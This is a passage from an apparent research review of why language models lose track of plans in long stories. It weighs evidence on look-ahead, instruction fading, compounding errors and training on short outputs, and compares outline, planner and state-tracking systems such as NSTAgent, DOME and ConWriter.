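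Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found a longer look-ahead in rhyming verse. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, they gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and had it complete the couplet. It wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Internal features representing "rabbit" and "habit" became active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected the model to improvise the line and look for a rhyme at the end.

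They then changed those features to see whether the model used them. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line that ended in "habit" instead. The "rabbit" features also helped produce the word "like" earlier in the line, which sets up the comparison. In 25 other poems, the researchers inserted the feature for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended its line with the inserted word 70% of the time. For example, a line about moonlight that originally ended in "the peaceful night" ended with a lone white rabbit instead.

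Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The model may not always plan, or their tools may have missed some plans. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) repeated the carrot example on the newer Claude Opus 4.6, using a method that translates internal activity into text and back. When they changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the text and fed the result back into the model, the rhyme changed about half the time, though some of the new lines were odd.

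### How far ahead does the planning reach?

Studies of smaller, openly available models suggest that looking ahead even one line of verse, about eight tokens, is unusual. The ending of a novel can be more than 100,000 tokens away.

Hanna and Ameisen set two conditions for planning. The model's representation of a later word must cause the model to write that word, and must shape the words in between so that they lead to it. In couplets, the larger Qwen-3 models met only the first condition. Changing the models' internal features for the rhyme changed the final rhyme in about 40% of cases, but the rest of the new line suited the new rhyme no better than the original line did.

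In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested three families of open models with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, they found information about the coming rhyme in the internal state at the line break. They then replaced that state with one from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this switched the ending to the other rhyme in up to 63% of samples. It had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, because those models kept drawing on the last word of the first line while they wrote the second. In ordinary prose, the internal states predicted the token eight places ahead no better than word frequencies did.

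Other studies give more evidence that models plan ahead. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports evidence of implicit planning across 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. In *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025), Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues found that how far ahead models plan depends on the task. Models kept information about later tokens when a task required it, but mostly kept information about the next token in exercises that depended on local grammar.

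A few studies look for plans on the scale of a paragraph or a whole answer. *ParaScopes* (Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues, 2025) tried to reconstruct the next paragraph from the internal state of a 3-billion-parameter model at a paragraph break. The results were about as good as reconstructions from the paragraph's first five tokens. Reconstructing an outline of the whole answer from the start of the answer was harder. The reconstructed outlines had at least loosely the right subject in 61% of cases, but only 24% shared even minimal details with the real outline.

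Some broad properties of an answer seem to be present in the model's internal state from the start. *LARFT* (2026), a paper on length instructions, reports that the internal state at the first token predicts the answer's length. *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (2025) predicted which animal a model would choose as a story's character. The prediction was accurate at the beginning, less accurate in the middle, and more accurate again as the choice approached. Hanna and Ameisen object that predictable text need not be planned. When a model writes 0, 2, 4, 6, the later numbers are predictable, but the model can produce each one from the number before it.

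Riedl's strong claim is therefore wrong, since some models choose a word in advance and write towards it. A weaker version is still plausible, because no one has found an internal plan that connects chapter 2 of a novel to its final scene. Putting the ending in the prompt may reduce the need for such a plan. The model can draw on the requested ending when it writes the final scene, just as Qwen and Llama drew on an earlier word to rhyme, and this helps the scene match the request. But the scene also depends on set-ups that the model should have written many chapters before.

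### Do instructions fade?

Riedl gave a second reason for drift. As a story grows, a model forgets more of its beginning, either because the beginning no longer fits in the context or because the model's attention favours recent text. Attention is the mechanism that decides how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. The argument runs as follows:

1. The user states the aim once, at the start.
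2. The model pays less attention to the aim as more text follows it.
3. Text that receives less attention has less influence on what the model writes.
4. Later passages therefore follow the aim less closely than earlier ones.

A model could plausibly attend less to an instruction as the text grows, because each attention component divides a total weight of 1 among the tokens in the context. If it divided the weight evenly, a 60-token instruction would receive 10% of it in a 600-token context and 0.1% in a 60,000-token context. But attention is rarely even. In Gemma-3-27B, Ma and Rui found three components that put at least about 95% of their weight on a single token, the rhyme word. So a model can in principle keep a few components fixed on an instruction however much text follows.

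In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) put the answer to a question in one of several documents and varied that document's position. Models did best when it came first or last and worst when it was in the middle. With 20 or 30 documents, GPT-3.5-Turbo could do worse than it did with none. This is evidence against the idea that models simply use information less well the further back it is, because the beginning of the context, where users usually state their aims, was one of the best places to put information.

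In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (2024), Kenneth Li and colleagues gave each of two chatbots its own instructions and had them talk to each other. LLaMA2-chat-70B and GPT-3.5, both now several generations old, drifted noticeably from their instructions within eight rounds. The researchers attributed this partly to the models' declining attention to the instructions.

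In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) ran a cleaner test on newer models. Each model received a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each assigned a number from −99 to 99. In the basic version, the model then received one word per turn, added that word's number to a running total and reported the new total. The researchers supplied the facts and the plan, so the model only had to keep following the instructions.

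To isolate the effect of length, the researchers replaced all of a model's earlier answers with correct ones. Smaller models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, as expected from the fading argument. But the drop in accuracy was smaller for larger models, and three with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were nearly perfect at turn 100. The test is easier than writing a novel, because 100 short turns contain much less text and every correct answer in the history gives the model another example to follow.

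The same researchers saw models stop following an instruction for a different reason. They told models to think step by step before answering, but the conversation history showed only the bare answers from earlier turns. After a few turns, the models stopped reasoning and gave bare answers too. Leaving the earlier reasoning in the history fixed this. The instruction was only a few turns back, so the models probably stopped following it because recent examples contradicted it. A novel may drift in the same way if several chapters in a row ignore the required ending, since each gives the model another example of ignoring it.

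A model can also fail to act on an instruction that it is able to find in its context. Wan and Chen's judge model found planted contradictions across a whole novel when instructed to look for them, but the narrators in Ma and colleagues' film test completed little of the plot even with every plot step in their context.

### How small errors compound

The third explanation needs no change in the model during the task. Yann LeCun gave a version of it in a 2023 talk with a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". It rests on these assumptions:

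1. A long output takes *n* steps, and the model gets each one right with the same probability *p*.
2. Success at one step does not change the chance of success at another.
3. One error ruins the whole output, and the model never repairs it.
4. The chance of success therefore shrinks towards zero as *n* grows.

To succeed, the model must get the first step right, then the second, and so on. Because the steps are independent, their probabilities multiply:

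P(success) = *p* × *p* × … × *p* = *p*ⁿ

At 99% per step, a 100-step task succeeds 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it succeeds 90% of the time. Sinha and colleagues turn the formula around to find how long a task can be before the success rate falls to a chosen level *s*. Setting *p*ᴴ = *s* and taking logarithms gives:

*H* = ln *s* / ln *p*

For a 50% success rate, rounding up to a whole step gives the last column of this table:

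| Accuracy per step | Success over 10 steps | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps | First length with success below 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | Almost 0% | 14 steps |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 693 steps |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 6,932 steps |

Sinha and colleagues point out that this formula, usually cited as bad news for long tasks, also means that small gains in accuracy per step can greatly extend the length of task a model can manage. Going from 99% to 99.9% looks like a tiny improvement on a test of single steps, but it makes the manageable task ten times as long.

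For stories, a planned event is a better step to count than a token, because one weak word does not ruin a story and many different words can be right at the same point. If every token were a step, an 8,000-token story at 99.9% accuracy would almost never succeed. In the tower story, freeing the princess and never locking her up again is one error that prevents the planned ending. A knight who changes horses for no reason is a smaller fault, because the story can still end as planned.

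### Do errors make more errors likely?

Sinha and colleagues used their running-total task to check whether accuracy stays constant. All but the two smallest of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models they tested were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without an error when it had to answer without reasoning first. If its accuracy had stayed at 99% per turn, that chance would not have fallen below 50% until turn 69.

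The models almost never had trouble looking up numbers or adding pairs of numbers as separate tasks. Their errors came from having to do both while keeping track of the total. Larger models lasted much longer than smaller ones before failing, although the task needed no extra knowledge.

Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added the right amount to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong, so the decline was not just old errors carried forward.

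Sinha and colleagues rewrote the conversation history to separate two possible causes of the decline: the length of the history and the mistakes in it. When the history was fully correct, any remaining decline came from length. They then replaced some of the earlier answers with wrong ones. The more wrong answers the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. The researchers call this self-conditioning. They suggest that a model trained to produce a likely continuation will make more mistakes when the history is full of them.

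Larger models were better at handling length, but not at handling their own errors. Even the three models with more than 200 billion parameters became less accurate as the researchers added wrong answers. So the steps are not independent, and *p*ⁿ can overestimate the chance of a flawless run. If accuracy fell steadily from 99% on the first of 100 steps to 97% on the last, that chance would be about 13% instead of 37%.

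"Thinking" models, trained with reinforcement learning to reason in writing before they answer, did not show the effect. At turn 100, Qwen3 models with thinking turned on were about as accurate when all their earlier answers were wrong as when all were right. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. The training may have taught the models to aim for success instead of producing a likely continuation. The models also reasoned about each turn without referring back to their earlier answers.

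A novelist cannot use that second method, because a new chapter has to fit the earlier ones. Showing the model only its most recent turns also worked in the experiment, but it has the same problem. A model can keep a running total from just the last total and the next number, but a model writing a novel loses the facts and promises in the early chapters if they are dropped from its context.

Asking models to check their own earlier answers worked less well. It helped Gemma3 models at first, but the checking filled their context sooner, and they then failed more sharply. Qwen3 thinking models gained almost nothing and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while checking.

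Thinking also let models do more in one turn. When Sinha and colleagues gave all the words at once, models without written reasoning managed no more than about six additions. The longest list that each thinking model could total correctly at least 80% of the time was 2,176 words for GPT-5, 432 for Claude Sonnet 4, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These are 2025 models, and the gap between them shows how quickly such a limit can change.

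The task is artificial, so the researchers also read labelled failures from three tests of AI agents. They judged that self-conditioning resembled about 20% of the failures on GAIA (a test of general assistants), 33% on WebShop (an online shopping test) and 48% on ALFWorld (a household simulation). These are rough estimates, because someone has to decide for each failure whether the agent was repeating its own mistake.

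### What if the model can recover?

The assumption that one error ruins everything matters even more than independence. Suppose a story that is on course goes off course with probability *e* at each step, and a story that is off course returns with probability *r*. If *a*ₙ is the chance of being on course after *n* steps, then:

*a*ₙ₊₁ = (1 − *e*)*a*ₙ + *r*(1 − *a*ₙ)

If *r* is 0, this gives the old formula, with *p* = 1 − *e*. If *r* is above 0, the chance of being on course settles at *r*/(*e* + *r*) instead of falling to zero. With a 1% chance of going off course and a 10% chance of returning, it settles at about 91%, however long the story gets.

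Recovery and accuracy seem to be partly separate abilities, so a single figure for accuracy per step would not capture both. In *Evaluating Long-Horizon Reasoning and Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, Schweim and Ahmad (2026) found that the length of the task chains a model could complete was only partly correlated with how well it recovered from errors. GPT-5 was best at both, but some smaller models recovered well even though they could complete only moderately long chains.

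The LessWrong post *5 hypotheses for why models fail on long tasks* reports that agents' failure rate falls as a long task continues, which also contradicts a constant failure rate, but in the opposite direction from self-conditioning. Its author has worked at METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can complete. The finding need not conflict with self-conditioning, because agents may fail hard tasks early, so the runs still going after several hours would mostly be on tasks that suit them.

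A model that writes a story straight through can't always repair a missing set-up, because it can only change what happens next. For example, once the princess has died, no character can lock her in the tower alive. A writer who can revise can always go back and add the set-up to an earlier chapter.

### Training on short outputs

The last explanation concerns the examples a model learned from:

1. In post-training, models learn what a good answer looks like from examples and rewards.
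2. Most of those answers are short.
3. Models perform less reliably on outputs unlike the ones they trained on.
4. They therefore stop early or lose their way when someone asks for a long output.

The best evidence is about outputs that stop too early. In *LongWriter*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) noted that models could read 100,000 tokens but struggled to write more than about 2,000 words. When they fine-tuned a model on sets of examples with different maximum lengths, the longest text it would write grew with the longest examples in the set. They then built 6,000 examples of 2,000 to 32,000 words by having a model plan each piece and write it section by section. After training on these, models could write more than 10,000 words in one go.

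Wu, Bai and colleagues (2025) showed in *LongWriter-Zero* that a model can learn to write long answers without long examples. They trained a base model, Qwen2.5-32B, with reinforcement learning that rewarded length, writing quality and structure. It scored higher on WritingBench than much larger models such as DeepSeek-R1. A lack of long examples can explain why a model stops early, but developers can overcome this by rewarding long answers directly.

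However, stopping early is a different failure from drifting. A 1,500-word tower story that ends with the princess locked up and the king dead is too short but reaches the required ending, while a 10,000-word version can be long enough and still miss it. None of the three rewards in *LongWriter-Zero* specifically checks whether a story reaches a required ending.

Training could cause drift less directly. A base model learns to predict each word from the correct preceding text, even where it would have written something else. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that fails to predict *an* before *accountant*. The training text supplies *an* anyway, so the model is penalized little for not having looked ahead. It also isn't trained to continue from its own mistakes. Sinha and colleagues describe reinforcement learning as an old remedy for this, because the model then has to continue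 from its own output.

If this is right, training on short tasks helps explain why models look ahead so little and recover so poorly, so it does not compete with those explanations. The LessWrong post makes a similar distinction. Short tasks are easier to create, and developers can afford more of them, so models probably get little practice at long ones. That would explain how the weakness arose, but not what goes wrong during a long task.

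### Which predictions hold?

Each explanation implies a different pattern of drift:

| Explanation | Where drift should appear | How fast it should grow | How well this fits the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No looking ahead | At set-ups that a distant event needs | With the distance between set-up and payoff | False over a line of verse in some models; open over chapters |
| Fading instructions | Far from the instruction | Gradually, as the context fills | Good for older and smaller models; weak for large ones over 100 short turns |
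| Compounding errors, constant rate | Anywhere, with equal probability | Errors rise in a straight line; flawless runs fall exponentially | Fits some counts of story errors; fails on the running-total task |
| Compounding errors, self-conditioning | After earlier errors | Faster as errors accumulate | Good for models that answer without thinking; not seen in Qwen3 thinking models |
| Short training outputs | Beyond the lengths used in training | Suddenly, near that length | Good for stopping early; little evidence on missed endings |

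The number of contradictions in Li and colleagues' stories grew roughly in proportion to length, as we would expect if the error rate were constant. If training limits were the only cause, we would expect a sharp break at some length instead. Wan and Chen saw no such break up to 100,000 words, but their system wrote chapter by chapter from an outline, so no single output was that long.

The prediction about set-ups is the hardest to test, because a missing set-up may cause no visible problem until the end. There is a hint in Yun and colleagues' payoff test, where knowing where the story was going helped models a great deal, at least when that point was only one sentence away.

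The elf princess novel from the start of this report fits none of the patterns neatly. In its first chapter, the King died instead of the Queen and her other daughters, although the outline was in the context and little text had followed it. The outline's influence is therefore unlikely to have faded, and the model did not need to look ahead to an event that the outline had already named. An ordinary error, which *p*ⁿ allows at any step, is more likely. But the second chapter opened with the right caskets, so the model returned to its plan after the error, which the formula rules out. Chapters 3 and 4 repeated the handmaiden's introduction from chapter 2 word for word, and there the model does seem to have followed its own earlier text instead of continuing the story.

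## Outlines, plans and running records for language models

The model had an outline for the elf princess novel but departed from it in the first chapter. An outline can keep a story on course only if its plot works and the model follows it. Language models can fail at either plotting the story or following the outline.

### Can a language model plan a plot?

Wang and Kreminski tested plotting separately from prose. They gave six models three problems from the planning literature, each with its own requirement:

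- In the spy story, every action must be possible when it happens.
- In *Aladdin*, every deliberate action must also serve a goal that the character has acquired.
- In the snakebite Western, the characters' plans must also come into conflict.

The prompt described the characters, places, objects and starting facts, and listed every available action with its preconditions and effects. Where motives or conflict mattered, it also defined them in words. The model answered with a sequence of actions, and a logic solver checked it. The shortest valid plans had 7 steps for the spy story, 12 for *Aladdin* and 6 for the Western. The table gives the number of valid plans in 30 attempts:

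| Model | Spy story | *Aladdin* | Western |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 13 | 0 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26 | 0 | 2 |
| o1-mini | 28 | 0 | 6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 30 | 15 | 6 |
| o1 | 30 | 14 | 20 |

The last three models reason in writing before they answer, and only two of them ever solved *Aladdin*.

The researchers also tested the spy story with feedback. The model gave one action at a time, and the solver either carried it out and described the new situation or explained why it was impossible. GPT-4o's score rose from 13 to 29, so its main difficulty was probably keeping track of the story world. On larger maps, even with feedback, GPT-4o sometimes set off for the gun, turned back for the key, then turned back for the gun again, and never finished. Plans that failed on large maps often had the main events in the right order, with the gun and the key before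 the guards, but skipped steps in between.

Most of o1's invalid plans for *Aladdin* would have worked as sequences of events, but they failed because they contained actions without a motive. In one, Aladdin kills the dragon because it threatens him, then takes the lamp and casts a love spell for no reason. The models often relied on motives the plan hadn't established, although the prompt told them not to. In the spy story, by contrast, o1 rarely invented a path that wasn't on the map. Wang and Kreminski suspect that models learn to leave motives unstated from published stories, which usually let readers work out why characters act.

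In the Western, some plans met the definition of conflict without producing much of a story. The solver did not require an intended action to be possible if the character never carried it out, so o1 had characters intend to take the medicine from wherever they were, instead of travelling to the store.

These models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones would probably do better. At the time, the planner Glaive solved *Aladdin* in 0.06 seconds, while o1 took about 100 seconds per attempt and failed more than half the time.

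### Combining a model with a planner

A planner can't work without a hand-written list of actions, and a language model knows about far more actions than anyone could list. Neural Story Planning, a 2022 method by Ye, Riedl and others, uses the model in place of the list. Farrell and Ware (2024), in *Planning Stories Neurally*, describe how it works backwards from the ending:

1. Ask a language model what must be true for the ending to happen.
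2. For each of these conditions, look for an event already in the story that makes it true.
3. If there is none, have the model invent one.
4. Treat the conditions of each new event in the same way.

In the tower story, the model might list a sword as something the knight needs to kill the king, and then add an armourer who gives him one. Nobody has to describe swords or armourers beforehand. But the method loses the planner's guarantee, because a condition that the model omits never becomes an open condition. If it omits the condition that the knight must be free, the story could have him kill the king while he is still locked in a cell.

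Invention can also be unwelcome. Farrell and Ware point out that a dragon is no use to a 3D game that has no animated dragon. They therefore kept the hand-written actions and used GPT-3.5-turbo only to guide the search. At each point, their planner describes the story so far in plain sentences and asks the model for two things that could happen next. It then compares each possible action *a* with the set of suggestions *S*:

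*d*(*a*, *S*) = min over *s* in *S* of [1 − (1 + cos(*a*, *s*)) / 2]

Here cos(*a*, *s*) measures how similar two sentences are, from −1 to 1, after another model has turned each into a list of numbers. The planner multiplies *d* by 100 and rounds it to get the action's cost, and it explores the plan with the lowest total cost first. In one example, the model suggests that the hero walk to the market, which he can't reach directly. The planner assigns a cost of 4 to walking to the crossroads, which is on the way, and 8 or 9 to unhelpful actions such as the hero attacking himself.

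They asked for two suggestions because a single one usually favoured the protagonist. Asking for only one would have steered the search away from stories in which the protagonist has to lose.

Farrell and Ware compared the guided planner with a search that tries all shorter plans before longer ones. On eight of the ten problems they analysed, the guided planner examined fewer partial stories before it found a solution. On the hardest, the number fell from 163,109 to 2,300. On the other two it rose, in one case from 1,349 to 2,851. It is less certain that the guided planner saves time, because it looked up which actions had a motive in a table from an earlier, exhaustive search.

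The suggestions also depended on familiar words. In one problem, a hero wants to bring medicine to a cottage. When the researchers changed the names but not the logic, so that a bandit wanted dirt at a basketball court, the average search grew from 28 partial stories to 72. Bad suggestions only slow the search, though. The planner still checks every action and the ending, so it can't return a plan that misses the goal.

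### When the writer ignores the plan

In *The Tomato Festival*, Dueifi and Eger had ChatGPT turn Glaive's plans into stories of up to about 27,000 words, with one chapter for each step. For each chapter, they gave the model the previous chapter and a sentence describing the next step. The model then rewrote every chapter using summaries of the chapters before and after it.

The stories often followed the plan, but not always. In one version of a Western heist, GPT-4o had the robbery take place in chapter 3. The robbers then escaped on a pirate ship and went looking for a powerful artefact. By chapter 30, they were deciphering inscriptions about a "Convergence of Realms". Dueifi and Eger explain that the previous chapter and the plan's next step both influenced what the model wrote, and that the most likely continuation sometimes didn't follow the step. Their prompt may have made this worse,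 because it presented the step as the model's own earlier output instead of as part of the user's request.

The only instruction in another step was that a character sells tomatoes. In one story, this became a chapter in which the three protagonists organise a tomato festival with local farmers to pay for their travels. Unlike the pirate story, this one followed its plan, but the festival breaks the tone of the chapters before and after it, which are about a mysterious stranger.

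### Outlines since 2018

In most systems for long stories, the language model writes its own outline and then follows it, without a separate planner. *Generating Long-form Story Using Dynamic Hierarchical Outlining with Memory-Enhancement* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) traces this approach back to a 2018 system by Fan and colleagues, which generated a premise and then a story from it. In 2019, Plan-and-Write split the work into planning and writing, while Tambwekar and colleagues instead rewarded a model for approaching a goal event. Re3 added separate stages for rewriting and editing in 2022, and DOC made the outline more detailed in 2023.

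The model finishes all these outlines before it writes any prose, so they can't include what it invents while writing. If the king loses his hand in a scene that the outline describes only as a battle, the model won't find the injury in the outline when it writes chapter 9.

### How NSTAgent keeps its record

NSTAgent (Narrative State Tracking Agent), Wan and Chen's novel-writing system, works from an outline that it never revises and keeps a record of what the chapters have established. It first writes a premise of about 300 words and then, for stories longer than 10,000 words, a synopsis and a division into acts. From these it makes the outline, which gives each chapter a title, a description and a word count. The outline has 10 chapters for a 10,000-word story and 40 for a 100,000-word story.

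The record is the system's narrative state. After chapter *t*, it is *s*ₜ = (*C*ₜ, *P*ₜ, *F*ₜ):

- *C*ₜ holds a snapshot of each character: location, goal, relationships, knowledge, possessions and condition.
- *P*ₜ holds past events that the outline doesn't mention but that may matter later.
- *F*ₜ holds future requirements, which are things that a later chapter must deal with, such as a planted clue or a promised confrontation.

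For each chapter, the model can reread up to three earlier chapters and run up to five searches. It then writes the chapter from the outline and the current state, and submits one update:

- *C*ₜ: each new snapshot replaces the character's old one.
- *P*ₜ = *P*ₜ₋₁ ∪ {new events}
- *F*ₜ = (*F*ₜ₋₁ ∪ {new requirements}) \ {fulfilled requirements}

The symbol ∪ adds entries to a list and \ removes them. In the novel based on the tower story, some of the updates might look like this:

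| Chapter | What happens | Update |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | The king loses his left hand | His snapshot now includes the missing hand |
| 5 | A stranger gives the princess a letter to open when the king dies | Her snapshot includes the letter; a new requirement says that she must open it |
| 9 | The king goes hunting | His new snapshot must mention the hand again |
| 38 | The king dies and she opens the letter | The model removes the requirement |

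When the model writes chapter 9, its input includes the fact that the king has one hand, so it is less likely to give him a longbow. But each new snapshot replaces the whole of the old one, so the missing hand disappears from the record if the model doesn't copy it over.

The state stays much shorter than the story. At the end of one 110,700-word novel, the state was about 18,500 words long and held 17 characters, 153 past events and 6 open requirements.

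### What the record improved

Wan and Chen compared NSTAgent with a simpler system that follows the same outline but rewrites a summary of the story after every chapter. The table shows contradictions per 10,000 words, counting every report from the judge model:

| Story length in words | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, rolling summary | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, NSTAgent | GPT-5.6 Luna, rolling summary | GPT-5.6 Luna, NSTAgent |
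|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9.2 | 6.4 | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| 20,000 | 10.9 | 8.4 | 9.0 | 7.7 |
| 50,000 | 11.5 | 8.9 | 9.1 | 7.7 |
| 100,000 | 11.8 | 7.2 | 9.4 | 7.2 |

At 10,000 words, the record made no measurable difference with GPT-5.6 Luna, presumably because a good summary can hold everything that matters in such a short story. By 100,000 words, it lowered the density by 2.2 with that model (95% confidence interval 0.9 to 3.5) and by 4.6 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash (2.9 to 6.4). The result for GPT-5.6 Luna is less certain than its confidence interval suggests, because the judge often records one contradiction under several types. When Wan and Chen counted only the types of error in each story, the difference at 100,000 words shrank to 0.9 and was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

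The improvement did not cost more. A 100,000-word story on DeepSeek-V4-Flash cost about $1.32 with NSTAgent and $1.39 with the rolling summary.

One pair of stories shows how a summary loses facts. The prompt describes a videotape that implants false memories in anyone born after 1990, so characters keep citing their birth dates. In the rolling-summary version, Dr Vale says early on that she was born in 1961. The summary later lists her birth year as "approximately 1963", and near the end the story gives her birth date as 6 February 1963. In NSTAgent's version, she says she was born in 1969, and her later snapshots repeat that year.

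A record can also preserve a mistake. In a short horror story, GPT-5.6 Luna called a bishop Armitage in the opening chapter and Haldane a few chapters later. The state listed him as Haldane, and he kept that name for the rest of the story. The judge reported 15 contradictions in this story and 6 in the rolling-summary version. NSTAgent has no step that compares a new entry with the earlier text. It does have a tool for correcting earlier chapters, but the models used it between 0.1 and 2.3 times per story on average.

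Wan and Chen also removed parts of the system, using DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 20,000-word stories:

| Version | Contradictions per 10,000 words | Abandoned plot elements per 10,000 words | Writing quality out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full NSTAgent | 8.4 | 0.53 | 9.14 |
| Without the state | 9.4 | 0.84 | 9.05 |
| Without rereading, searching or correcting | 9.8 | 0.62 | 8.98 |
| Rolling summary | 10.9 | 0.70 | 8.99 |

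Both removals made the results worse. Without the state, the model reread and searched the earlier chapters 53 times per story instead of 31, but still made more errors.

The version without the state lacks all three lists, so the experiment can't show how much the future requirements contribute. The rise in abandoned plot elements suggests that they help, but past events and character snapshots could also help a model return to an unfinished plot line. Evidence from the longest stories is conflicting. At 100,000 words, NSTAgent reduced abandoned plot elements from 1.18 to 0.85 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but only from 1.94 to 1.90 with GPT-5.6 Luna. Removing only the list of requirements would show how much it contributes.

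None of the comparisons measures what the outline contributes either, because every version in the table follows one.

### Future requirements and open conditions

NSTAgent's future requirements and a planner's open conditions both list what a story still needs, but they differ in where the need comes from. A passage creates a future requirement, as the stranger's letter does, and a later chapter has to deal with it. An open condition is something a later event needs, and the planner looks for an earlier event to supply it. If the princess must stab the king in chapter 38, for example, her need for a knife is an open condition, and someone has to give her one before then.

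NSTAgent has no list for needs like the knife. Only its outline can arrange early events to prepare for the ending, and no program checks that each event in the outline makes the next one possible. Its stories can therefore also lack set-up for later events, a problem that a model writing straight through often can't repair.

A planner does not return a plan while its list still has an open condition, but NSTAgent stops when it has written the last chapter in the outline, even if requirements remain on its list. Its 100,000-word stories ended with about nine open requirements on average. Some of these may be deliberate loose ends. In one story, a villain uses a magic bell to drain a widow of her grief, and the final state still records that he will want more victims. A program could reject the last chapter until the model had resolved each requirement or marked it as intentionally left open.

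A planner also protects a condition between the event that establishes it and the event that needs it. NSTAgent has nothing like a causal link. If the princess burns her old papers in chapter 20, no rule ensures that the letter survives until chapter 38. The requirement is in the prompt, so the model may well take it into account, but nothing checks that it does. The model also judges for itself when it has fulfilled a requirement.

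Wan and Chen used a check of this kind in training. They trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, to write chapters with NSTAgent's tools, and half of each reward depended on how accurately it updated the state. A judge penalised the model for inventing facts and for removing requirements without a proper payoff. Contradictions rose from 15.6 to 16.8 per 10,000 words by training step 16, then fell to 12.1 by step 48. These figures come from a single training run and 20 test stories.

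### Letting the outline change

Wang and colleagues attribute some contradictions and repetitions to the fixed outline. If chapter 4 turns out differently from the outline, chapter 5 may follow a plan that no longer fits. Their system, DOME, begins with a rough outline in five parts, from exposition to resolution. It expands each part into three more detailed outlines only after writing the parts before it. The rough outline stays fixed, so the system can change only how the story reaches its planned ending.

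DOME stores its story as short facts of the form ⟨subject, action, object, chapter⟩, such as ⟨stranger, gives letter to, princess, 5⟩. Before writing each new passage, it retrieves facts about the characters and things involved. Wang and colleagues report that this memory reduced conflicts by 87.6%. They counted conflicts with their own measure, which uses the same kind of stored facts.

In Wan and Chen's test of 10,000-word stories, DOME with DeepSeek-V4-Flash produced 16.8 contradictions per 10,000 words, compared with 9.3 when the model wrote the whole story in one pass. DOME also needed about 3,500 calls to the model per story, mostly to maintain its memory. These results don't show that flexible outlines are a bad idea, because Wan and Chen ran an adapted version of DOME on only 20 prompts, and DOME differs from NSTAgent in its memory as well as its outline.

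### Checking every scene

Updating the outline and keeping a record both rely on the model to notice a problem. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ConWriter*, add an explicit check before a scene can enter the story. For each scene *t*, the system first writes down three lists:

*o*ₜ = (Preₜ, Postₜ, Forbidₜ)

Preₜ lists the facts that must be true before the scene, Postₜ lists the changes the scene must make, and Forbidₜ lists the changes it must not make. For the scene in which the king imprisons the princess, Preₜ could say that both are alive and she is free, Postₜ could say that she is locked in the tower, and Forbidₜ could rule out the king's death. The model then drafts the scene, and ConWriter checks the draft against the lists. If it finds a violation, it has the model rewrite the sentences responsible and checks again. If the scene still fails after a limited number of attempts,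 the system rejects it and leaves its memory unchanged.

These lists closely resemble the preconditions and effects of a planner's action, which a person writes once for each type of action. ConWriter instead produces new lists for every scene, and a scene can pass because the lists left something out.

ConWriter's designers tested it on 20 ConStory-Bench prompts with three models at three lengths. Its error density was lower than that of single-pass writing in eight of the nine combinations, and both densities were zero in the ninth. DOME's error density was lower than single-pass writing's in five combinations and higher in four. The absolute numbers are small. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash and a target of 12,000 words, ConWriter halved the density from 0.66 to 0.33, or from about 16 reported errors to about 8 across all 20 stories.

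Removing any of ConWriter's three main components seemed to make it much worse, but the versions missing a component also wrote about twice as much text. Without the scene check, for example, the density in the 3,000-word test rose from 0.13 to 0.68, while the average story grew from about 3,600 words to 7,700. With a target of 6,000 words, the complete system wrote about 6,800 words with a density of 0.30. Comparing the version without the scene check to these longer stories is fairer because the lengths are closer, and it cuts the apparent benefit of the check by about a third.

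### Does a better outline make a better story?

Good outlines don't reliably lead to good stories, so developers who test only the outline to save money may misjudge the finished text. Song (2026), in *A Multi-Framework Comparison of Outline Stages in Long-Form Generation with LLMs*, rated outlines and finished texts separately for seven writing methods, including DOME, and the two sets of ratings agreed only moderately. The correlation was 0.45 between an outline's faithfulness and the text's relevance, and 0.52 between the outline's consistency and the text's coherence. A plain request with no special method produced the lowest-rated outlines, with an average of 2.76 compared with 4.36 for the best method, but it came first on one of the two scales for finished texts.

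This evidence is weak because Song had each method extract an outline from an existing text instead of planning a new story, used only six source texts for the writing test, and had the same model write and judge. The paper's tables of outline scores are also inconsistent, with a method called CogWriter ranked second of seven for overall quality in one table and last in another. The comparison gives no reason to trust an outline score as a substitute for reading the story, but it can't establish how closely outline scores and story quality are related.

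### What a fixed outline costs

Dehn thought that authors discover much of their story by writing it, and a frozen outline prevents this. Suppose that by chapter 12 of the tower novel, the captain of the guard has become the most interesting character and has a better reason than the knight to kill the king. A human novelist might have the captain kill the king instead, but NSTAgent has to follow its outline, in which the knight does it.

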